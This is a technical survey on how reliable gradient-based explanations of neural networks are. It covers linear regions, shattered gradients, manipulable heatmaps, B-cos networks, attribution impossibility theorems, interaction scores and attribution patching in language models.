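Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know whether the poor localisation comes from the network or the heatmap. The radiologists marked where a finding was, which isn't necessarily what the network used to detect it. But a standard DenseNet-121 uses global average pooling, which makes Grad-CAM exact for the cells of the last convolutional layer, apart from the ReLU and the rescaling. If Saporta and colleagues applied Grad-CAM at that layer, as is usual, the poor localisation can't come from averaging the gradients or linearising the classifier part.

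The coarse grid is a more likely cause, particularly for thin tubes and small lesions. The evidence for a bright cell may also lie well outside the area it covers on the heatmap. Or the network may recognise a device from one end of it, or from something that usually accompanies it, such as the patient's position. The outlines aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but covering the device in the X-ray and checking whether the score falls would be a start.

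## How far from an input does a linear description hold?

The gradient of a ReLU network describes changes in the class score exactly until some unit switches on or off. How far one can trust a linear explanation depends on how soon that happens and how much the gradient changes when it does.

### Linear regions

For a network with one hidden layer, write D(x) for the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each ReLU that is on, or active, and a 0 for each that is off. The output is then

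f(x) = W₂D(x)(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = W(x)x + b(x),

where W(x) = W₂D(x)W₁ and b(x) = W₂D(x)b₁ + b₂. A deeper network has more of these matrices but the same overall form. All inputs that produce the same pattern of active units share the same W and b, and together they make up a linear region. Inside a region the gradient is W everywhere.

Two units are enough to show what happens at a boundary. Take the score

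f = 4·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

At (1.05, 1) both units are active, so f = 5x₁ − 3x₂ − 1 = 1.25 and the gradient is (5, −3). Lowering x₁ by 0.1 switches the first unit off, so f becomes x₁ + x₂ − 1 = 0.95 and the gradient becomes (1, 1). The score falls by 0.3, whereas the fall calculated from the old gradient is 0.5. The second input also changes from evidence against the class to evidence for it.

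If z(x) is a unit's input, including its bias, the unit switches at a distance of |z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖ from x. The smallest such distance across all units is the distance to the nearest boundary. At (1.05, 1), the distance is 0.05/√2, or about 0.04, for the first unit and 0.74 for the second.

### The size and number of regions

A network with N ReLUs has 2^N possible patterns of active units, and a specially designed network can have exponentially many linear regions. One design produces a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth using only 3n + 4 units. But Hanin and Rolnick (2019) show in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that a little random noise in the weights destroys most of this structure. They prove that with random weights, the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to N. Roughly speaking, each unit's input crosses its threshold only a few times along the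 line, so each unit adds only a few boundaries.

Hanin and Rolnick trained small, fully connected networks to recognise handwritten digits with 95% to 98% accuracy, and counted the linear regions along lines through a blank image and a training image. The count fell slightly early in training and then rose again, but stayed near the number of units, N. The average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary was between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N. For three layers of 64 units, that is about 0.002 to 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white moves the input a distance of 1, more than a hundred times as far.

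If VGG-16, which has about 13.5 million ReLUs, followed the same rule, the nearest boundary would be about 10⁻⁷ away or less. The smallest change an ordinary image file can record in one pixel is 1/255, so probably no two different images would share a region. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used only small networks without convolutional layers.

Other counts are also limited to small cases. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) counts every linear region of some trained digit classifiers with only 22 hidden units. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) bounds the number of regions in a ball around a data point. If only C units can switch inside the ball, the ball contains at most 2^C regions. This bound is small for small balls, and when C is zero, the linear description is exact throughout the ball.

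Crossing one boundary usually matters little in a large network, because it switches only one unit among millions. For a real heatmap, the distance to the nearest boundary is therefore less informative than how fast the changes add up as the input moves farther away. The two-unit example was different because the first unit supplied most of the gradient, so losing it changed the explanation completely.

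### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how the gradient changes with the input in networks with random weights, a single input and a single output. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. It drifted gradually, like a random walk, in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

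The explanation comes from counting paths. The gradient is a sum over all the paths from input to output, and a path contributes only if every unit on it is active. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the units in each layer are active for any one input and a quarter are active for both of two inputs, as if coin flips decided. Over L layers, a fraction (1/2)^L of the paths is active for one input and (1/4)^L for both. Different paths have uncorrelated weights, so the correlation between the two gradients is

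(1/4)^L / (1/2)^L = 1/2^L.

For ten layers, this is about 0.001.

Skip connections slow the decline, because the signal they carry doesn't depend on which units are active. In a ResNet with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network during training, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. The theory predicts a correlation of 0.1 for 100 layers, or 0.7 if each layer's own contribution is scaled to a tenth.

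These results are for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The coin-flip assumption also fits two unrelated images better than two nearly identical ones, which would share most of their active units. So we can't use the formula to predict how much a heatmap changes when someone slightly alters a photograph.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested how small changes to an image affect attribution maps for SqueezeNet, a trained ImageNet classifier. They randomly raised or lowered each pixel by 8, about 3% of the usual range of 0 to 255. For gradient saliency, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average over 512 images. Two unrelated maps would share only about 2%. The random noise did not substantially change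 the maps' overall shape, so the ranking of single pixels is much less stable than the broad region that a viewer sees.

The useful range of a gradient also seems to differ between images. Rosenzweig and colleagues compared their nonlinear maps with a version that reused the original image's gradient at every step. Following that gradient led to the chosen class almost at once in some examples, but only after half or more of the image had been blurred in others. The class's initial probability did not predict how much blurring was needed. "Whistle" started at 0.06% and needed 5% to 10% of the image blurred, while "sombrero" started at 0.01% and needed 75% to 95%. Rosenzweig and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's curvature but did not measure the curvature.

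### Curvature and unstable heatmaps

In a smooth network, a small step δ changes the gradient by approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian. Ghorbani and colleagues use a simple score, S = g(w·x), to show why inputs with many pixels are vulnerable. If w has length 1 and d equal entries, changing every pixel by ε can move w·x by ε√d. For a colour image with 150,528 values, this is 388ε, so changes too small to see can add up to a large step. But in this model every entry of the gradient changes by the same factor, so the heatmap keeps its pattern. The pattern can change only if the network has at least two units, as in the example above.

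A network's heatmap can change while its answer stays the same. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* by considering the surface formed by all inputs with the same score. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface curves, moving along it changes the gradient's direction without changing the score.

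Suppose the score is x₁² + x₂². Inputs with equal scores lie on a circle around the origin, and the gradient points straight outwards. The inputs (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) have the same score and are only 0.014 apart, but the gradient assigns all the importance to x₁ at the first and to x₂ at the second.

For two inputs p and p₀ with equal scores, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d(p, p₀).

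Here h is the gradient rescaled to length 1, λ is the largest curvature of the surface in the neighbourhood, and d is the length of the shortest path between the inputs along the surface. On the circle, the curvature is 1/0.01 = 100 and the path is 0.0157 long, so the bound on the change in h is 1.57. The actual change is √2, or about 1.41. The constant C depends on the network's weights, and β measures how sharply its activation functions bend. The theorem applies to smooth networks whose gradient is bounded away from zero. In a ReLU network the surface has kinks, so β is infinite and the bound sets no limit.

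The bound allows large changes but doesn't show that they occur, so Dombrowski and colleagues also looked for them in VGG-16. They tested six methods on 100 images each, including integrated gradients, LRP and guided backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM. For every method, they found barely visible alterations that made an image's heatmap resemble another image's heatmap. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was about 0.001. The theorem covers only the gradient, so the evidence for the other methods is experimental.

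The heatmaps may still be correct despite this instability. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that gradient saliency correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both inputs, and that this sensitivity changes quickly between them. But a doctor who sees a highlighted area on a scan would probably assume that the same area mattered in an almost identical scan, and a correct gradient doesn't guarantee that.

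### Smoothing the explanation or the network

Because the bound is proportional to β, Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing the heatmap on a smoother copy of the network and keeping the original for predictions. In the copy, they replace each ReLU with the softplus function, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), whose slope rises gradually from 0 to 1. Setting β to around 1 restored the heatmaps of altered images to nearly their original form and also made heatmaps harder to alter. For a network with a single layer, they prove that this smoothing is equivalent to SmoothGrad with a particular kind of noise and unlimited samples. The smoothing method takes one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50.

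A smoothed heatmap is more stable partly because it describes a different function. In the two-unit example, the true gradients at the two inputs are (5, −3) and (1, 1). With β = 1, the smoothed gradients are (2.8, −1.3) and (2.7, −1.2). These are nearly the same, but neither is close to the true gradient at its input, and the x₂ component at the second input has the wrong sign. The smoothed gradients summarise the slopes over a wider neighbourhood reasonably well, but they describe the network poorly at the input itself.

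Training the network to curve less would avoid this mismatch. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest constraining a network's nonlinearity during training, and Dombrowski and colleagues leave changes to training for future work. Neither group measured how lower curvature would affect accuracy. The closest evidence is in Ghorbani and colleagues' appendix, where they replaced the ReLUs with softplus units in a network that classifies small photographs into ten classes, then retrained it. Its accuracy stayed at 73%, but they don't report whether the trained network was less curved, and the result may not hold for more accurate networks. Balduzzi and colleagues start training from weights that make the whole network linear, which let them train about 200 layers without skip connections in preliminary experiments. That removes shattering at the start, but training can still add curvature later.

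### B-cos networks

Some researchers instead design networks that have an exact linear summary at every input. *B-cos Networks* (2022) replaces the usual weighted sum and ReLU with a unit that computes

|cos(a, w)|^(B−1) · (w·a).

Here a is the unit's input, w is a weight vector of length 1, and cos(a, w) measures how closely the two point in the same direction. The unit has no bias, and when B = 1 it is an ordinary linear unit. When B = 2, an input of length 10 produces an output of 8.1 if the cosine is 0.9, but only 0.1 if the cosine is 0.1. A unit can produce a large output only when its weights align with its input, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the data.

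For a given input, the cosine factor is just a number that rescales the weights. Each layer is then a matrix multiplication, and the matrices multiply together into one:

f(x) = W(x)x.

The row of W(x) for a class shows the pattern the network responded to, and multiplying each weight by its input gives contributions that add up exactly to the score. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) gives the same derivation. A ReLU network without biases also has the form W(x)x, but *B-cos GNNs* (2026) notes that its weights do not in general align with the input.

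The matrix that *B-cos Networks* says "faithfully summarises" the network's computation does reproduce the arithmetic at one input, but it leaves out how the input determined the cosine. For example, when a single unit with B = 2 and weights (1, 0) receives the input (3, 4), the cosine is 3/5. The output is therefore 0.6 · 3 = 1.8, and the contributions are 1.8 and 0. The second input gets a score of zero even though removing it would raise the output to 3, because the input would then align perfectly with the weights.

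The contributions still seem to predict the effect of removal better than the usual methods do. *B-cos LM* (2025) converts BERT, a language model often used to classify text, into a B-cos network and measures how far its prediction falls when the highest-scoring words are removed. On this measure, the B-cos explanations beat the strongest methods applied to ordinary BERT models by an average of 14.63 points. That comparison is between two different models, but the B-cos explanations also beat the other methods when all were applied to the same B-cos model. *B-cos GNNs* describes B-cos networks as competitive in vision and language, so the redesign may lose little accuracy. As with CAM, however, the explanation applies to the redesigned network and not to the original.

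### Language models as linear maps

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, obtains an exact linear form for existing language models without retraining them. For one text, he computes the attention weights and the normalisation statistics and treats them as constants, as some versions of LRP do. He does the same with the gates in activation functions such as Swish, x · sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid is the gate. Differentiating what is left gives a matrix Jᵢ for each input token, and

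y = Σᵢ Jᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token i and y is the one the model produces to predict the next token.

The reconstruction is very accurate for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ at standard numerical precision and 10⁻³ at half precision. The ordinary gradient matrix did not reproduce the output. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden broke the matrices into their strongest components and translated these into words. Several corresponded to "bridge", "Golden" or "highway", though in early layers the words were unintelligible.

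Accuracy at one input is a weak test, because many linear maps pass it. If the input is (1, 2) and the output is 6, the weights (6, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 2) all reproduce the output, but each gives a different explanation. Unlike an arbitrary map that fits the output, Golden's map comes from the model's own weights, but it still depends on which factors one chooses to hold constant.

Suppose a gated unit in Llama multiplies Swish(x₁) by x₂, with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2. The output is 2.86 · 2 = 5.72. Golden holds the Swish factor constant, which attributes the whole output to x₂. Holding x₂ and the sigmoid in Swish constant instead would attribute it all to x₁. Both choices reconstruct the output exactly, but setting either input to zero would make the output zero.

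Despite the paper's title, the map is also not a local approximation in the usual sense. At x = 1, Swish outputs 0.73 and has a slope of 0.93, but holding the gate constant gives a slope of 0.73. The frozen version therefore has the right value but the wrong slope, whereas a frozen ReLU network has the right value and slope. Golden acknowledges that the map is nearly exact only at the input used to compute it, and expects it to be "extremely different" a short distance away.

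The linear map doesn't explain how the text set the gates and attention weights, which is a large part of what a language model computes. Some replacement models also hold attention fixed, so they don't explain how the attention weights were set either. The strongest components of the matrices also need careful interpretation, because the map only has to be right for the actual input. A component that points in another direction describes how the frozen network would treat a different input, which the real model would process with different gates.

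Golden offers some evidence that the matrices contain more than the one output. He took the matrix for "The Golden Gate" from a middle layer, applied it to the input vectors xᵢ of a different text, and mixed the result into the model's activations at that layer. Qwen 3 then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Gemma 3 continued a sentence about a trip to New York with a made-up Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". Golden reports three pilot examples and does not compare the method with simpler ways of steering a model.

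Golden also argues that the small range matters less for language than for images, because text consists of separate tokens and nobody needs to explore the space between them. That is reasonable if the aim is only to describe one prediction. But people usually want to know what the model would have done with a different word, and changing a word moves the input well outside the range where the map holds. Predicting the effect requires running the model again, with newly set gates.

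## Can one score per input describe a nonlinear computation?

Consider two small networks with two inputs each. One computes a version of AND, the other a version of OR:

AND = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and OR = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂).

When the inputs are 0 or 1, AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and OR outputs 1 if at least one is. Both networks output 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

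Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line between these points. For AND, the gradient is zero over the first half of the line and (1, 1) over the second. For OR, the order is reversed. The average gradient is therefore ½ for each input in both networks, and each input's score is also ½. The Shapley values are also ½, because the whole change comes from adding the second input in AND and the first input in OR, and each input is added first in half of the orders.

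What these scores miss is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't account for:

F(1, 1) − F(1, 0) − F(0, 1) + F(0, 0).

This is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR, where either input alone is enough to output 1.

| Measure | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Shapley values | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
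| Gradient × input | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Fall in output if one input is removed | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Pairwise interaction | +1 | −1 |

More generally, suppose a network outputs 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 1), and u when only one input is on. The Shapley values are ½ and ½ whatever u is, but the interaction is 1 − 2u. If the inputs are two patches of a photograph, u determines whether covering one patch is enough to change the answer.

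Removal scores separate AND from OR, because two inputs give only four outputs. With three inputs, suppose one network outputs 1 when at least one input is on, and another outputs 1 when at least two are. If all three are on, removing any one changes neither output, so every removal score is zero. Every Shapley value is ⅓ in both networks, so neither method separates them. A function of ten on/off inputs has 1,024 outputs, and ten scores can't in general determine them.

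### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a large group of methods, the scores may not support even simple conclusions, such as whether raising an input would raise the output. The theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. They also require a moderately rich class of possible models, which neural networks easily provide.

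Even with one input, two functions that behave differently can get the same score. Suppose f(x) = x and g(x) = min(3x, 2 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both functions go from 0 to 1, so any method that satisfies completeness gives the input a score of 1 in both cases. But at x = 1, f is rising and g is falling. The same thing happens with more inputs in any network that adds up separate functions of its inputs, because integrated gradients and SHAP then score each input using only its own function.

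Suppose someone uses a rule to decide from the score whether the output is rising. If the rule gives the answer "rising" with probability p when the score is 1, it is right about f with probability p and about g with probability 1 − p. Tossing a weighted coin without looking at the network would do as well. A rule is "no better than random guessing" if its worst-case rate of correct answers for models that have the property and its worst-case rate for models that lack it add up to at most 1.

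The theorems describe worst cases over a whole class of models, so they don't give the error rate for the networks people train in practice. Their conclusions can also fail for a narrower class. For example, if the classifier part is known to be linear, the cells' exact contributions determine the effect of removing any combination of cells. The theorems don't cover Grad-CAM because it is not complete in general, but that is not a reason to prefer it.

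Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the plain gradient, which isn't complete, gives the right answer if the question concerns a small enough neighbourhood. The gradient is 1 for f and −1 for g. For a larger neighbourhood, one can run the model repeatedly on inputs from it. At x = 1.1, f outputs 1.1 and g outputs 0.9, so we can tell whether this particular increase raises the output.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much an explanation adds to what one already knows. They start with the set of functions the model might be and keep those that give the observed prediction. An explanation is informative if it narrows this set enough to lower its Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random noise. If the model might be any differentiable function, its gradient at one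 point is not informative, because functions with the same value and gradient at that point can differ almost arbitrarily elsewhere. SHAP is also not informative if the model might be a decision tree of any depth.

The gradient becomes informative if one also knows that the function's slopes and curvature are small. If the curvature is at most M, the output at a distance r from the input differs from the linear estimate by at most ½Mr². An explanation can also be informative if it is guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood of the input. Günther and colleagues call current local explanations "meaningless" without this kind of assurance from the developer, and they doubt that such explanations could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. This verdict is too sweeping for heatmaps, because their analysis concerns tabular data and leaves images to future work.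 A person looking at a heatmap also usually knows more about the classifier than that it is differentiable, though seldom enough to put a number on its curvature.

### One function, several neighbourhoods

If scores are valid only near the input or along a certain path, disagreement between methods is less surprising. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight common methods all fit a linear model g to the network f around an input x. Each chooses g to minimise the average of an error ℓ(f, g, x, ξ), where ξ is a random change to the input. The methods differ in how they draw ξ and how they measure the error.

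For the plain gradient, ξ is random noise that shrinks towards zero, and for SmoothGrad it is noise of a fixed size. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero, multiplies the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1. Gradient × input does the same with a number very close to 1. These four methods fit the slopes of f. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion instead set some of the inputs to zero and fit the outputs of f, and they differ in how they weight the possible combinations. The eighth method, C-LIME, adds noise as SmoothGrad does but fits outputs.

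For the OR network, gradient × input describes how the output changes only near (1, 1), where the output is flat, while integrated gradients also accounts for the slope nearer the baseline.

Han and colleagues add a "no free lunch" theorem. However accurate a linear explanation is in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d, the smallest worst-case error that any linear function could achieve over the whole input space. To prove this, they choose a neighbourhood that includes the input where the explanation is most wrong. The explanation's error at that input can't be smaller than d, because even the best linear function has a worst-case error of d.

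For AND on inputs between 0 and 1, d is ¼ in absolute error. AND has an interaction of 1 and a linear function has none, so the linear function's errors at the four corners, combined with the interaction's plus and minus signs, must total 1 in size. At least one of the four errors is therefore ¼ or more. The function ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ¼ is never wrong by more than that. The interaction sets a minimum on the error of every linear explanation, whichever method produces it.

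The theorem doesn't show that the second neighbourhood matters to anyone, since it may be far from the input. The practical lesson is to choose the neighbourhood first. Han and colleagues tested this on small networks trained on two tabular datasets, one on life expectancy and one on home loans. They altered the inputs that each method ranked as least important and measured how little the prediction changed. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best when they set those inputs to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when they added noise. An occlusion test of a heatmap therefore favours methods that approximate the effect of occlusion.

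This account does not cover Grad-CAM or DeepLIFT. Han and colleagues put Grad-CAM among methods whose scores are independent of the model, which is hard to reconcile with the randomisation tests, where its maps changed along with the weights. A better reason to exclude Grad-CAM is that it can fail even when the model is already linear. Their framework requires a method to recover a linear model exactly in at least some neighbourhood, and Grad-CAM can't do this in the two-cell example because it averages away the difference between the weights.

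### Scores for pairs of inputs

The obvious repair is to score interactions as well. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, do this by applying integrated gradients twice. The first application gives input i a score, which is itself a function of all the inputs. The second measures how much input j contributes to that score. For two different inputs the result, which they call Integrated Hessians, is

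Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ.

All the scores, including each input's score for its interaction with itself, add up to F(x) − F(x′). The formula uses second derivatives, which are zero in a ReLU network except at the kinks. Janizek and colleagues therefore first replace the ReLUs with smooth softplus units, which requires no retraining.

The Integrated Hessians paper gives two examples of what interaction scores add. The first is a network that computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is on. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives both inputs a score of zero at both (0, 0) and (1, 1). Integrated Hessians gives a negative interaction at (1, 1), where the two inputs cancel each other. In the second example, two networks classify the sentiment of the sentence "this movie was not bad". A transformer that correctly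 classifies it as positive has a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network that classifies it as negative relies mostly on negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, extend Shapley values instead. In the version for pairs, an input's own score is its effect when added alone to the baseline, F(i) − F(∅). For a pair, they add the inputs in random order, stop when the first member of the pair is about to be added, and compute

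F(T with i and j) − F(T with i) − F(T with j) + F(T),

where T is the set of inputs already present. The pair's score is the average over all orders. These scores also add up to the total change, but the pairs absorb any interaction among three or more inputs.

An older method, the Shapley interaction index, keeps the Shapley values for single inputs and adds scores for pairs. On AND and OR, the three methods give different results:

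| Method | AND: each input | AND: pair | OR: each input | OR: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley interaction index | ½ | +1 | ½ | −1 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.33 | +0.35 | 0.67 | −0.35 |

The Integrated Hessians values are the limits as the softplus units become sharper, with Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ added together. All three methods get the signs right, but the sizes depend on the method. The Shapley interaction index doesn't add up to the output, since its total is 2 for AND and 0 for OR, while both networks output 1. *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains that each Shapley-based index is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms, so choosing an interaction score raises the same kind of dispute as choosing a score for single inputs.

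The number of network runs needed to measure interactions grows quickly. A 14 × 14 heatmap has 196 cells, which form 196 · 195 / 2 = 19,110 pairs and more than 1.2 million groups of three. Measuring every pair once, with all the other cells present, takes 19,307 runs: one for the whole image, 196 with one cell removed and 19,110 with two removed. The Shapley–Taylor index averages over many choices of which other cells are present, so calculating it exactly takes exponentially more runs. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest sampling orderings of the inputs, or scoring only the inputs that already have high attributions. The second shortcut could miss both inputs of the XOR network, which have scores of zero.

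Janizek and colleagues estimated that even a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples with 500 inputs each. Their method scales better because backpropagation can compute many second derivatives in parallel. When the inputs are individual pixels, the number of pairs is still a problem, and no one could read a table of them all. *SmoothHess* (2023), which measures interactions in ReLU networks by blurring the network with random noise, puts the number of entries at about 10¹⁰ for an ImageNet picture and describes this as a common problem for all interaction methods.

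Most interactions may be close to zero, however. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, rely on this to explain language models with about 1,000 inputs. They mask some of the words and write the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each group of words, that switch between plus and minus as words in the group are masked. If m = 1 means that an input is present and m = 0 that it is masked, the two networks above become

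AND = ¼ − ¼(−1)^m₁ − ¼(−1)^m₂ + ¼(−1)^(m₁+m₂),

OR = ¾ − ¼(−1)^m₁ − ¼(−1)^m₂ − ¼(−1)^(m₁+m₂).

The terms for single inputs are identical, and the networks differ only in the constant and the pair term. SPEX chooses its masks using methods from error-correcting codes, so it can find the few large terms without testing every group of inputs. In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", it finds that "never" and "fails" act together, whereas methods that score words separately count both words as positive. On long inputs, SPEX reconstructed the model's output under random masks up to 20% more faithfully than single-word scores did. It still needs tens of thousands of model runs for a 1,000-word text, and it relies on only a few interactions being large.

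### Answering a narrow question

Many purposes don't require the whole function. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue that explanations are statistics of a complicated function, and that researchers should treat them like any other statistic. A town's average income hides how unequal the incomes are, but is still useful to anyone who knows what an average is. Bordt and colleagues complain that papers on explanation methods rarely discuss how the numbers relate to the questions people have. Bordt and von Luxburg also co-wrote the paper by Günther and colleagues, and the two positions are compatible because a score can be a correct statistic and still leave most of the function undetermined.

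For AND, ½ is the correct score for each input when dividing the output equally between two interchangeable inputs, but it is a mistake to use that score for the effect of removing one input, which lowers the output by 1. Class activation maps likewise measure only one effect, that of removing a cell of the last feature maps, and they measure it exactly even if the earlier layers are highly nonlinear.

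Dhamdhere and colleagues consider scores for single inputs "quite useful despite their simple form", but note that they don't reveal the network's logic. Their example is a program that classifies the sentiment of a text. If a word for a race or religion gets a high score, the program may be biased, and an engineer can replace the word and run the program again. A low score is weaker evidence that the program is unbiased. In the XOR network at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives both inputs a score of zero, yet removing either one changes the output from 0 to 1.

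### From input–output behaviour to internal steps

Even a score for every interaction, or a list of the outputs for every possible input, would not identify a network's internal steps, as the two networks for the absolute value showed. The same is true of AND. Because max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z), it is also equal to

x₁ + x₂ − OR = x₁ + x₂ − 1 + max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂).

A network built this way computes OR first and subtracts it from the sum of the inputs. It always gives the same output as the original AND network, so the interaction scores are the same. Even DeepLIFT, whose scores can depend on the internal steps, gives (½, ½) for both networks.

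More tests on the inputs can't help, even masking thousands of input combinations as SPEX does. Its successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), contrasts this kind of attribution with mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal mechanisms and aims to stop treating models as black boxes.

The two versions of AND differ internally. At (1, 1), the ReLU in the first network is on and outputs 1, while the ReLU in the second is off. If the ReLU's output is fixed at zero, the first network outputs 0 for every input. The second still outputs 1 at (1, 1), but outputs −1 instead of 0 at (0, 0). Intervening on an internal unit can therefore distinguish two mechanisms that no experiment on the inputs could tell apart, although in a larger network several different circuits may still fit the results.

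## How large is the linear error inside language models, and can it be corrected?

A language model has too many internal units to intervene on each one, so researchers often estimate the effects of interventions from a gradient. These estimates rely on a linear approximation that direct interventions don't need.

### Activation patching

Activation patching compares a model's runs on two prompts that differ in one detail. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda gives GPT-2 Small, a language model with 144 attention heads, the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store ...", which should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the right continuation is "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Nanda measures the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

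The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt, replacing the activation at one chosen place with the stored one. The later layers continue from there. Suppose the difference in scores is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. If patching one head's output raises the difference from −3 to 1, that head carries much of the information about which name occurs twice. The parts of the model that detect English text, or predict that a name comes next, behave the same way in both runs, so they don't affect the comparison.

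Researchers can also patch corrupted activations into the clean run, and the result may differ. In the OR network, either input alone is enough, so patching one clean value into the corrupted run, (0, 0), raises the output from 0 to 1, but patching one corrupted value into the clean run, (1, 1), changes nothing. In the AND network, only the patch into the clean run has an effect. Nanda therefore describes patching into the corrupted run as a search for components that are sufficient for the answer, and patching into the clean run as a search for those that are necessary.

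Neither direction uses a linear approximation, but each patch needs its own forward pass. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Testing them all would take 2.7 billion forward passes for a single pair of prompts.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. If a is an activation in the run that the researcher alters, a′ its value in the other run, and M the measured output, then

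effect of the patch ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a,

with the gradient taken at a. This is the first-order term of Taylor's expansion. It is also, apart from the sign, gradient × input applied to an internal activation, with the other prompt supplying the baseline.

The method takes one forward pass for each prompt and one backward pass, which together take about as much compute as four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimates that the method reduces compute by a factor of about 30,000.

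Nanda compared the estimates with real patches in GPT-2 Small and found them good for the outputs of heads and of most layers. They were poor for the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token to which every layer adds its output. Replacing the whole stream is a much larger change than replacing one head's output, which is only a small part of it. The estimates were also poor for the first MLP layer, one of the small networks that transform each token separately. Nanda suspects that this layer acts as an extension of the model's vocabulary table, whose entries are separate points with little meaning in between, so a gradient at one entry gives little information about another.

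Nanda presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by real patching. An overestimate does little harm, because the test exposes it. A component with a large effect but an estimate near zero is a greater danger, because nobody will test it.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation in the softmax that sets the attention weights. To compute how much one token attends to another, a head compares a query from the first token with a key from the second, which gives a score z. If only this key changes, the attention weight is a sigmoid function of z.

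When z is 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. If the patch lowers z to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, a change of −0.498. The linear estimate is −6 · 0.0025, or about −0.015, which misses 97% of the change.

Kramár and colleagues propose a corrected method, AtP\*, which computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after them. In the example, it would multiply the gradient by the true change of −0.498. DeepLIFT also replaces a slope at one point with the difference between two runs. Applying the AtP\* correction to all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

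The other reason is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, so that its total effect is 1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −10, the estimated total is 0, so an 11% error in one part makes the neuron appear to have no effect.

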